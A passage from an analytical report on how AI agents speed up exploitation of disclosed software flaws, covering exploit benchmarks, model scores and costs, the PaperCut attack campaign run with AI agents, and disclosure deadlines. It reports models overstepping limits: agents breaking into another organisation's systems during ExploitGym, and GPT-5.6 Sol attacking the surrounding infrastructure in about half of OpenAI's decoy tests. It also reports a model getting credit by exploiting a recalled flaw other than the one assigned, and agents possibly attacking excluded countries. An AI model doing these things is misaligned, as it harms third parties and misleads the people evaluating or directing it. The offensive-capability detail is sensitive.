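The comparison measured how much the public description of a flaw helped the agent. Without the description, the agent had to find the flaw as well as write an exploit for it. GPT-4 was evidently much worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The study did not measure uplift, because nobody tried to exploit the same flaws without AI.

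Fifteen flaws are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and a result of 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 60% and 98%. The gap between 13 and one is far too large to be chance, so the small sample does not undermine the main finding. But 15 flaws cannot represent the range of software that attackers target, which limits how far the finding extends.

Larger tests gave lower scores at first. CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known flaws, and an agent succeeds if it causes one of eight kinds of harm, such as reading private files. The best early agents succeeded on five of the 40 (13%). CyberGym has 1,507 flaws from open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the original program but not the patched version. The best early score was about 20%.

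In early February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues) still listed top scores of 12.5% and 28.9% on the two tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached 74% on CyberGym, and by June three models scored between 82% and 86%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models are close to the highest possible score, partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

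OpenAI had stopped using CVE-Bench by September 2026 for the same reason. Its version left out the description of the flaw and the source code, which makes it closer to the condition in which GPT-4 exploited one of 15 flaws. The two tests used different flaws, so their results don't show a trend, but the lack of a description is clearly a smaller obstacle to exploiting ordinary web applications than it was.

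### Two harder tests

A crash shows that an attacker can reach a flaw, but turning the crash into control of the machine usually takes much more work. Two tests published in May 2026 measure that work.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description and the patch. V8's normal defences are on, including a sandbox that confines the damage from a flaw to one part of the program's memory. The test divides an exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and a program checks each step.

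Mythos Preview managed to run its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws, counting each flaw for which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The count rose to 21 when Anthropic's researchers added a second round in which the test software prompted the model to continue or finish up (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). None of the eight publicly available models completed an exploit under the same conditions, but GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool.

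The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos Preview the score of 57.2 that Mosk cites. The score is the percentage of attack steps the model achieved, not the percentage of flaws it exploited. A model can earn many of the points by triggering flaws and getting partway to an exploit. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on the same scale, although Lee and Brumley saw it complete only one exploit.

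*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. Of its 898 real flaws, 520 are in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It therefore begins where CyberGym ends. To succeed, it must run its own code on a separate target and retrieve a secret stored there. Another AI agent then reviews the attempt and rejects it if the first agent used a different flaw.

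In the main test, the software's standard defences were off and each agent had one two-hour attempt at each flaw. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code at all, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on 25% to 29% of the flaws that do.

The reviewing agent greatly reduced the count. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 226 targets and GPT-5.5 on 210, but often through a neighbouring flaw that was easier to use. Only the stricter count measures how well agents exploit the newly disclosed flaw, although a real attacker would be satisfied with any way in. The figure of 157 may be slightly too high, because Claude was the only reviewer in Anthropic's runs. In a check against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted two of 28 attempts that had used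 another flaw. At that rate, about five of the 157 would have been counted wrongly.

These scores come from tests with the model makers' safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88% of cases. In the rest, it made no progress towards an exploit.

### What a working exploit costs

The time and cost of a successful attempt exclude what the agent spent on failed ones. Dividing the totals for all 898 flaws by the number of successes accounts for those failures. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Wang and colleagues' averages.

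| Model | Working exploits | Also worked with defences on | Average successful attempt | Agent time per success, with failures | Cost per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 55 minutes | 9.7 hours | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 50 minutes | 8.7 hours | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 51 minutes | 29 hours | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 18 minutes | 67 hours | $1,303 |

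A successful attempt by GPT-5.5 cost $23 on average, less than a tenth of the cost per exploit when failed attempts are included. An attacker who can't tell in advance which flaws will yield an exploit has to pay for the failures too. The attacker could reduce that expense by skipping flaws that look hopeless, whereas the benchmark made every agent try them all.

The average time to a successful exploit can rise as models improve. Mythos Preview is by far a better model than Opus 4.6, but its successes took 55 minutes on average, compared with 18 for Opus 4.6, because it also exploited harder flaws, which took longer.

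A success rate shows how many flaws an agent exploited within the time limit, but not how quickly. Suppose one agent exploits 50 of 100 flaws in ten minutes each, and another exploits the same 50 in 110 minutes each. Both score 50% under a two-hour limit. The limit also excludes exploits that would have taken longer, the same censoring that affects recent time-to-exploit figures. In a test with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept adding exploits well beyond two hours without clearly levelling off, while Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 within the first half hour.

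Exploits for V8 with its defences enabled cost more. Lee and Brumley's average attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204. Three attempts on each of 41 flaws come to about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws the model exploited. For one flaw, which it exploited in all three attempts, the median cost was $43. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use. The bounty doesn't measure the cost of human work, but it suggests that the model was already much cheaper than an expert on the flaws it could exploit.

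In the attempts where Mythos Preview got past V8's sandbox, it took a little over two hours on average to do so and then still had to complete the exploit.

### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. The score counts the best of five attempts at each flaw, and a model gets full marks only if it ran its own code in all 41 tasks. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

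On ExploitGym, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score is about 368 of the 869 flaws in an updated version of the test. If 60% to 70% of the 869 flaws can be exploited, Astra exploited 61% to 71% of those. Part of the improvement over Mythos Preview's 157 comes from a rule change, since OpenAI limited how much text the models could produce but not how long they could take.

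The updated test also keeps agents offline. Agents working on ExploitGym had earlier broken into another organisation's systems, and OpenAI later built decoy tests to see whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a hard task. Sol attacked it in about half of these tests and Astra in none. Such attacks matter for the scores as well as for safety, because an agent could get credit for an exploit by stealing the answer instead of writing one.

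A model can get better at finding vulnerabilities without being equally good at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the harder job of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. They supervised the work but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. These times include the search for the flaws, which an attacker starting from a public CVE can skip. They are also elapsed times for a system that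 could use up to 64 helper agents at once, so the total agent work may have been many times greater.

The security company Irregular independently tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. The successes varied in seriousness. One, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, which is much less serious than taking over the phone. Across its tests, Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per unit of text for both models. This estimate reflects how much text the models processed, so the difference in dollars depends on their actual prices.

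All the OpenAI results come from tests without the safeguards in the public product. The version of Astra that OpenAI launched refuses to write exploits, even to demonstrate a flaw.

### Whether the models had already seen the answers

The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are write-ups of how to exploit some of them. A model trained on those write-ups might do well without being able to exploit a new flaw. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw but got full credit for exploiting a different known V8 flaw that it recalled.

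Lee and Brumley tried to prevent simple copying by changing the program's memory layout on every run, so that an exploit with fixed values copied from elsewhere fails, as 429 submissions did. They think the models remembered general methods, much as a human researcher would, but they don't rule out that some exploits were memorised. ExploitGym also has some protection against copying, because complete exploits for many of the flaws it includes are not public and the reviewing agent rejects copies of known ones.

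Testing on flaws disclosed after a model's training data ends is a better safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a test, built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Of these tests, this one is closest to an attacker's position after a disclosure, when nobody has yet published an answer.

The drop from 100% to 39% looks like proof that memory accounted for most of the first score, but the two scores probably count different things. The second appears to be the share of attempts in which the model ran its own code, since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt, independently of the others, its chance of at least one success in five would be

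1 − 0.61⁵ = 0.92.

Best-of-five scoring could therefore account for most of the gap. But some flaws are probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts would help less than calculated, and memory could explain more of it. The newer flaws may also be harder. A fair test of memory would compare old and new flaws of similar difficulty and score them the same way.

Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test on recent vulnerabilities, so its 39% may include exploits that did not rely only on the disclosed flaw.

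Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts whose real-world exploits became public after the training cutoff of every model tested, so the models could not have recalled the exploits from training. Mythos Preview received each contract's code but had to find the flaw itself. With eight attempts at each contract, it exploited all 12 in a simulation and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model. Because the test covered only 12 small programs, it provides little evidence about browsers or operating systems.

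### The flaws agents still handle poorly

The Linux kernel was the hardest of the three areas in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview exploited 6% of the kernel flaws and 21% of those in ordinary programs, while GPT-5.5 exploited 11% and 14%. Many kernel flaws depend on the exact timing of events that the attacker doesn't fully control. The kernel's memory also changes constantly as other programs run, and a failed attempt often crashes the machine and leaves little information about what went wrong.

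Wang and colleagues also describe V8 as substantially harder to exploit than ordinary programs. It was harder for some weaker models, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited almost the same share of flaws in V8 as in ordinary programs. In ExploitBench, the public models made the least progress on flaws in V8's compiler, which translates JavaScript into faster machine code while a page runs. Such a flaw may appear only after several stages of translation run in a particular order. Mythos Preview exploited some of these flaws too, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the flaw.

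Defences remain a serious obstacle. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful ExploitGym attempts with standard defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again in 45 of 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, one with every available protection in place. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system, but they let it work for many hours with many helper agents. The results may also differ because Irregular and OpenAI chose different targets and defined "hardened" differently.

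Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench covers Windows, iPhones or the firewalls that attackers often target. Both supply source code, which attackers don't have for most commercial products. Attackers have to compare compiled programs, which are much harder to read. OpenAI tested how well models understand compiled code, using 262 compiled versions of 19 unpublished programs. Astra fully met the test's standard for working out what a program did in 88% of cases on the first attempt, compared with 56% for Sol. The lack of source code is therefore becoming less of a protection, although understanding a program is only part of exploiting it.

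The hard cases matter less for attacks than their prominence in the benchmarks suggests. Many of the flaws that attackers exploit are in WordPress plugins and similar web software, and many of those can be exploited without manipulating memory. Larkfile's missing permission check is this simpler kind of flaw. For such flaws, the near-perfect scores on CVE-Bench are probably a better guide than the 42% on ExploitGym.

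### Why a laboratory time is not time-to-exploit

The almost 600-fold difference between Mythos Preview's average of 55 minutes and RAND's 22 days for human experts does not measure the agent's uplift. The agent started with an input that triggered the flaw, most defences were off, and its average excludes every flaw it failed to exploit within two hours. RAND's experts worked on different flaws and to a different standard.

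One case comes close to comparing a model with experts on the same flaw. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote *ExploitBench*, had discussed a way of exploiting one of the 41 flaws with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for it, and the two had rejected the method as too complex. Mythos Preview made the method work. The known exploits worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. This is good evidence that the model can do expert work, but it doesn't show how much time an expert would save by using it.

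An exploit that succeeds in a laboratory may also need more work before it is useful to an attacker. Lee and Brumley's test checks exploits against one known version of V8. Real targets run different versions and settings, and may have software that monitors for attacks. Trail of Bits' private exploit for PHP2Shell, for example, did not mean that attackers could reliably break into randomly chosen servers.

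Time-to-exploit includes delays that laboratory measurements leave out, such as the days before an attacker decides to target the flaw. It can also be shorter than any time measured in a laboratory if attackers wrote their exploit before disclosure.

Suppose the thief who robbed Larkfile's customer on 14 March had spent two of the three days since disclosure writing the exploit. An agent that wrote it in an hour would have brought the theft forward to 12 March. The accounting firm still wouldn't have read its logs, and the honeypot would still have recorded its first attempt on 19 March. The official time-to-exploit would therefore have stayed at eight days, even though the attacker was two days faster.

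## From a working exploit to attacks on many victims

The harm from a working exploit depends on how many servers attackers reach before the owners protect them. Time-to-exploit does not measure this. Suppose 1,000 Larkfile servers are reachable from the internet on the day of disclosure, and owners patch or shield half of the unprotected ones every four days. An attacker who is ready on day 4 finds 500 unprotected servers, while one who is ready on day 12 finds 125. If somebody else attacked on day 1, time-to-exploit is one day in both cases.

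Such follow-up attacks predate AI agents. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in PaperCut, a print-management product. The company's chief executive writes in *Behind the scenes* (2026) that much of the damage came after the first round of attacks. Once details of the flaw were public, more groups began exploiting it, some of them state-sponsored. Attackers targeted PaperCut again in August 2026, and one of them used hundreds of AI agents.

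### Who attacked PaperCut first

The two PaperCut flaws started out as zero-days, but *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the impression that they were still secret when the agents attacked them. Huntress's *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attack on one of Huntress's customers on 26 August that lasted less than two minutes. At 9:42 the next morning, Australian time, a customer in the education sector reported a break-in to PaperCut, which published a warning that day. PaperCut released its first emergency patches about sixteen and a half hours after the customer's report, according to the log in its *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026).

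The operator of the agents started four days later. The security company Blackpoint Cyber found the operator's working files on an exposed server, and its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* dates the earliest of them to 31 August. The work began with collecting PaperCut's advisories and comparing patched and unpatched versions, which someone who already had a working exploit would have had little reason to do.

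The flaws were already public by then. watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* reports that the company's honeypots recorded exploitation from 30 August. CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on 31 August, and Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) noted the same day that Metasploit had a module for them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
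| 26 August | Huntress' earliest recorded attack | −1 |
| 27 August | PaperCut hears from a victim and publishes its warning | 0 |
| 28 August | PaperCut releases emergency patches (Australian time) | +1 |
| 30 August | watchTowr's honeypots record exploitation | +3 |
| 31 August | The agents' operator starts work and reaches a first victim | +4 |
| 10 September | PaperCut reports that new break-ins have slowed considerably | +14 |

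The flaws were n-days by the time the agents used them. PaperCut's time-to-exploit is −1 day and would be the same without this operator, because the agents changed how widely the flaw was exploited but not when exploitation began.

That conclusion applies only to this operator. PaperCut's chief executive says the company knows nothing about the first attackers. They may have used AI or worked by hand to find a combination of flaws that years of security audits had missed.

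### What the agents added

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* gives the most detailed public timeline. The operator went from an empty workspace to a first victim in just under four hours, and had full control of a victim's network two hours later. When the full campaign started, the operator broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

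The operator's pace of 11 organisations in 26 seconds is weak evidence of any contribution by AI. watchTowr saw an attacker at a different address take over one of its honeypots in under five seconds, and at that speed an ordinary program working on three servers at a time would take over 15 in 26 seconds. The operator also didn't keep up the pace, which would have covered all 395 organisations in about 16 minutes. Blackpoint's files show new servers still being added to the list on 2 September.

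It is also unclear how many of the break-ins the agents carried out themselves. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, writes that the agents did most of the work on their own. But according to Blackpoint, ordinary scripts handled the predictable parts, while AI helped with research, programming, troubleshooting and record-keeping. Blackpoint thinks AI mainly saved human effort, and sees no new technique in the campaign.

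The saving is clearest in what happened after failures. One file from 1 September sorts 291 failed attempts by cause, so the next round could address each one separately. Another file records a run against 517 servers on the same day. If both files describe the same run, it succeeded against at most 226 servers, and about half of the final total of 440 came from later attempts or newly found servers. A person working alone could have done all this, but would probably have given up on many of the difficult cases.

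The attackers collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers they had broken into, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, or 3% of those identified. This took them between 5 and 144 minutes. Yet days sometimes passed between a break-in and the next step, which GreyNoise attributes entirely to the operator's inaction. With the break-ins automated, the campaign seems to have been limited partly by how much attention the operator gave it.

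GreyNoise also thinks that the agents disobeyed. The operator had a list of 28 countries to avoid, and GreyNoise's count by country includes 20 servers in eight of them. But 16 of those 20 were in Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep these four countries out of new target lists. The agents may have attacked there before the operator told them not to. GreyNoise says that the list dated from earlier campaigns, so the two accounts don't fit together neatly. For the remaining four servers, a wrong entry in the database that matches internet addresses to countries would be explanation enough. (Markovic also names Russia among the countries with victims, but it isn't in GreyNoise's table.)

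Nobody knows how many of the 395 organisations would have escaped without the agents. watchTowr captured over 1,000 exploitation attempts by several attackers, some of whom would probably have reached the same servers. Also, 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks ran versions for which PaperCut had made no patch, so their owners had to move to a newer version or take the server off the internet. But by 10 September, most customers had patched, upgraded or taken their servers off the internet. An operator who had needed two weeks to prepare would have found far fewer open servers, which is the best reason to think that the agents' speed increased the number of victims.

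### How investigators recognise AI

Blackpoint could describe the AI's role only because the operator had left a directory open to the internet. A victim's logs would probably have looked like those from any other automated attack. The directory contained progress notes that read as if written by an assistant working for somebody else, including one about a long scan "interrupted by user". This is strong evidence that an AI wrote them, since a person has no reason to keep notes in that form.

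In most cases the evidence of AI use is weaker, and sometimes it is only a tidy coding style. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, calls the well-structured code and meaningful variable names in one criminal group's program "hallmarks of AI-generated output", but competent programmers also write code that way.

Timing is also an ambiguous sign of whether a person or an AI agent is carrying out an attack. watchTowr concluded that a person was controlling one of its compromised honeypots, partly because the intruder paused between actions as if to read the results. The intruder's first attempt to install remote-control software failed, and a corrected version arrived 52 minutes later. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds during an extortion attack called JadePuffer. The difference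 in speed is suggestive, but the two had different problems to fix. An agent also pauses while it waits for its model or for a person's approval, and a person who types slowly may still have used AI to write the code.

Attackers can also fake these signs. GreyNoise found scanners searching websites for passwords and keys under the names of web crawlers, the programs that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity use to read web pages. The requests came from 824 addresses, none of which appeared in the companies' published lists. The name Google-Extended was used in 263,849 visits, although no Google crawler uses it. An analyst who trusted the names would have wrongly attributed the scanning to the AI companies.

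Missed and false attributions can make a published count of AI-assisted attacks too low and also partly wrong. Suppose attackers use AI in 40 of 100 attacks and leave prompts or notes behind in 10 of those. Analysts also mistake tidy code for AI output in five of the other 60. The published count is then 15 instead of 40, and five of the 15 attacks did not involve AI. If companies search harder for traces the following year and find them in 20 of the 40, the count rises to 25 without any change in what attackers do.

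The known cases also make attackers who use AI look clumsy. Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks involve basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and leftover prompts. Investigators find the cases through those mistakes, so the sample leaves out attackers who secure their servers and delete their prompts.

### A forecast and what came of it

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in 2025 that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, and would further shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation. It expected AI to lead to more attacks of existing kinds "rather than creating novel threat vectors" (quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

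NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the agents faster, more exhaustive and cheaper to run than human attackers without them. The agency also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

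The forecast was right that familiar attacks would become faster and more numerous. Its prediction about time-to-exploit remains unconfirmed, because the NCSC observed how quickly agents work, not how soon after disclosure they start. Some of the weaknesses the NCSC mentions, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, are mistakes by one organisation. They have no CVE record or disclosure date, so attacks on them can't shorten time-to-exploit.

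The prediction about full automation is harder to judge. The PaperCut operator gave instructions and interrupted runs, which fits the prediction. The multi-agent system that Google and Mandiant found ran without human involvement, but it targeted popular web applications, and whether that counts as an advanced attack depends on how "advanced" is defined.

The NCSC's autumn statements seem at first to contradict one another. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise since September.

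The statements can both be true if attackers switched to AI without attacking much more often. For example, if agents were involved in 10 of 1,000 attacks in August and 100 of 1,050 in November, attacks with AI would have risen tenfold and all attacks by 5%. Better recognition of AI attacks could also inflate the measured rise in them, especially since the NCSC calls the current attack software noisy and easy to detect.

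### The delay before attackers get the best models

The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't cut off a criminal's access or make sure the model refuses harmful requests. The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

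The operator of the PaperCut campaign used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap held in August, the best open model on the day of the campaign was about as capable as the best closed model of late January or February. Breaking into 395 organisations therefore did not require the most capable AI, at least for flaws that were already public and being exploited by other attackers.

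By the same calculation, open models would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or early November, and would match GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027. The NCSC dates the rise from September, which is slightly too early for open models as capable as Mythos Preview to have caused it. Better attack software, or attackers learning to use what they already had, is a more likely cause.

The delay of six to seven months is an average over tests and may not hold for every task. Someone who buys stolen or resold access to a closed model avoids the delay entirely, but still has to get past the model's refusals. An operator can also make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it for longer, which helps more with trying a known exploit on thousands of servers than with writing a difficult one.

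### What attackers still have to decide

An attacker who gets a working exploit sooner still has to choose whom to attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals. The PaperCut operator's behaviour fits that view. Since July, GreyNoise had seen the same address attack products from Palo Alto Networks, Citrix and SonicWall, which are common on the edge of company networks and familiar to attackers. Attackers had also profited from PaperCut before. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) says that partners of the extortion groups Clop and LockBit exploited it in 2023.

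Goals can stay the same while the list of worthwhile victims grows. An attack pays if

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of a successful break-in and *c* the cost of an attempt. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each costs $200 of somebody's time, a victim has to be worth more than $2,000. If agents cut the cost to $2, anything above $20 will do. Of the 440 servers in the PaperCut campaign, 204 belonged to educational organisations, 21 to charities and religious bodies and 13 to libraries and archives, compared with six in finance and insurance. GreyNoise thinks that the large share of schools and universities reflects who buys PaperCut, and that seems right. But it also means that the operator made little effort to pick rich victims in advance. When break-ins are this cheap, an attacker can break in everywhere and choose afterwards, which may be what the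 operator was doing during the days of apparent inaction.

After breaking in, an extortionist still has to find something the victim will pay for, negotiate, and collect the payment without getting caught. Suppose a gang can handle ten negotiations a month. If agents raise its break-ins from 20 a month to 400, it still collects at most ten ransoms a month, although it can now choose the ten richest victims and sell access to the others.

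No public evidence shows that the PaperCut operator made any money. Nevan Beal of Blackpoint told The Hacker News that the methods fit somebody gaining access for later use, but that the evidence doesn't establish this (*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026). NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security centre, recorded no use of the flaws by ransomware groups in its advisory of 2 September, but the campaign was then two days old. Past break-ins through PaperCut have led to extortion, so the access may still prove valuable.

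JadePuffer is mixed evidence on whether AI agents can carry out extortion without a skilled human. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the security company that uncovered it, told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. But Aaron Walton of the security company Expel pointed out that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that it left the victim's data impossible to recover. A ransom sent to an invented address earns the attacker nothing, and victims have little reason to pay a gang that can't return their files. A better model or a more attentive operator would probably avoid these mistakes, so they are weak evidence that extortion will remain a human job.

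Attackers have always ignored nearly all vulnerabilities. Many flaws are in products that few people use or that nobody can reach from the internet, and making exploits easier to develop doesn't change that. However, the fourfold rise in attacks on flaws that Google rates as high risk is evidence that easier exploit development does lead to more attacks.

The share of CVEs attacked could stay the same even if agents did enormous harm. CISA's catalogue listed PaperCut's two flaws by the end of 31 August because of attacks unrelated to this operator. The catalogue has no field for the number of victims, so the 395 organisations did not change it.

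## How long a vulnerability should stay secret

The operator behind the PaperCut campaign began by collecting the vendor's advisories. PaperCut could not have kept these from attackers, because its customers needed the same information to protect themselves. Vendors and researchers can choose only when to publish and how much detail to include.

Most vulnerability disclosures are coordinated. The finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and the details become public once users can install the patch. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes this as a trade in which researchers offer insight and confidentiality, and maintainers offer a prompt response and credit.

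A disclosure deadline protects users from a vendor that does nothing. Without one, the vendor can leave the flaw unpatched for years while its customers don't know they are at risk. The threat to publish works only if the finder sometimes carries it out, so a policy of setting deadlines will occasionally expose a flaw that has no patch.

### Current deadlines

Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor releases one in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing its report, so that users can install the patch. Under its published policy, the team may allow 14 extra days when a patch is nearly ready, and it switches to a seven-day deadline if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC, the US coordination centre, normally publishes after 45 days, with or without a patch.

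Linux distributors, who package Linux for users, share vulnerability reports on private mailing lists. These lists keep a report secret for at most 14 days, as Dahlman (2026) notes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among open-source developers. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page sets a limit of 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, counted from when a fix is ready. The kernel's security team therefore asks people not to contact the distributors until the maintainers of the affected code have accepted a fix.

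The volunteers of CPANSec, who handle vulnerabilities in Perl libraries, cut their default secrecy period from 28 days to 14 in April 2026. They will extend it for authors who ask.

| Rule | Clock starts | Time allowed | Latest publication for Larkfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Report to vendor | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | 9 April |
| CERT/CC | Report to vendor | 45 days | 26 February |
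| Linux distributors' lists | First message to the list | 14 days | 26 January |
| Linux kernel | Fix is ready | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | 9 March, exceptionally 16 March |
| CPANSec | First contact with author | 14 days, extendable | 26 January |

Larkfile's maker learned of the software's flaw on 12 January and released the patch on 10 March. A two-week disclosure deadline would have been far too short, and even CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have passed 12 days before the patch.

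The Linux kernel made the most radical change of 2026 by removing the embargo for bugs found with AI. Its documentation now tells anyone who finds a bug this way to "treat it as public". Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, proposed the idea in early May, and Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* dates the rule to Linux 7.1.

Project Zero has kept its deadlines, but since July 2025 it has also named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a phone maker may take months to pick up a fix from the company that makes its chips, and that with early notice, the phone maker knows to ask for it. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about the change. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list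 was still active in November 2026, with 90-day deadlines.

### China's duty to report

Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required makers of software and network equipment in China to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. For Larkfile, the deadline would be 14 January, almost eight weeks before the patch.

The case for such a rule is that a ministry with early warning can protect important systems. The main objection is that the Chinese state also carries out attacks, and an early report gives it an unpatched flaw. American agencies have a similar conflict of interest over flaws they find themselves. A government process decides whether to tell the developer, and *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) points out that the decision depends partly on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. The EU's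 Cyber Resilience Act also requires reports to authorities, but only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Mosk found no sign that Chinese practice changed around April 2026. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws than before, and the share that independent bodies published stayed the same. Public records cannot show what the ministry does with the reports it receives.

### Whether somebody else will find the same flaw

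Supporters of shorter embargoes argue that others using AI will soon find the same flaw, that secrecy therefore protects users less than it used to, and that vendors can now patch sooner. The first claim has the strongest evidence.

Before AI agents, rediscovery was uncommon. RAND's 2017 study of privately held exploits estimated a rate of about 5.7% a year, or 1.4% over a 90-day embargo if the rate is constant. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports for more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found a higher rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Flaws selected for secret use may be harder to find than those in an ordinary bug tracker, which could explain the difference.

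Maintainers say they are receiving many more duplicate bug reports in 2026. Douglas Bagnall of Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, estimates that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once (Bagnall, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In the same discussion, kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman says duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In *Documentation*, a message about the kernel's new rules, Willy Tarreau counts about one duplicate a day over a week (Tarreau, 2026). He also ran a model on his own computer, and it found a recently published bug without any hint.

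One participant, posting as ROI AI, disagreed. They had reported about a dozen flaws to a large project and had not heard of any duplicates. If a third of that project's flaws had duplicates, the chance of finding none in 12 reports would be below 1%. Either rediscovery is rarer there than at Samba, or the maintainers had not yet compared the reports.

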